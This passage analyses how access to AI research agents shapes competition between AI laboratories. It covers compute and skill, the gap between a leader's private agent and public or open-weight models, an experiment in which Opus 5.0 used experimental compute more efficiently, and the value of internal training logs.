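How AI agents affect the scarcity of know-how depends on who can use the best ones. Suppose a company learns from experiments in proportion to its compute multiplied by its skill in using it. A newcomer with a tenth of the leader's compute and staff who are half as efficient learns a twentieth as much. If both companies let the same public agent choose their experiments, the skill gap disappears and the newcomer learns a tenth as much, with the remaining difference due entirely to compute.

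If the leader keeps its best agent to itself for three months, then at the rate measured in *TasteVal*, that agent is about twice as efficient as the public one, and the newcomer is back to a twentieth. The best open-weight model also lags by roughly three months, so a newcomer that relies on open weights is in about the same position, or a worse one if the leader's unreleased models are stronger still.

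More computing power may also provide some of the skill. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran, and it began to write down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping an experiment early. It used experimental compute 1.38 times as efficiently for 53% more money, though the uncertainty range for this gain includes zero. If the gain is real, a laboratory with many chips can use them to improve its agents' judgement as well as to run more experiments.

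An AI agent inside a leading laboratory can learn from the logs of the laboratory's abandoned training runs as well as from public records such as those of OPT, BLOOM and Marin. An agent outside has only the public records. If the unpublished logs contain much of what experienced engineers know, the same model will manage training runs better inside the laboratory than outside it.
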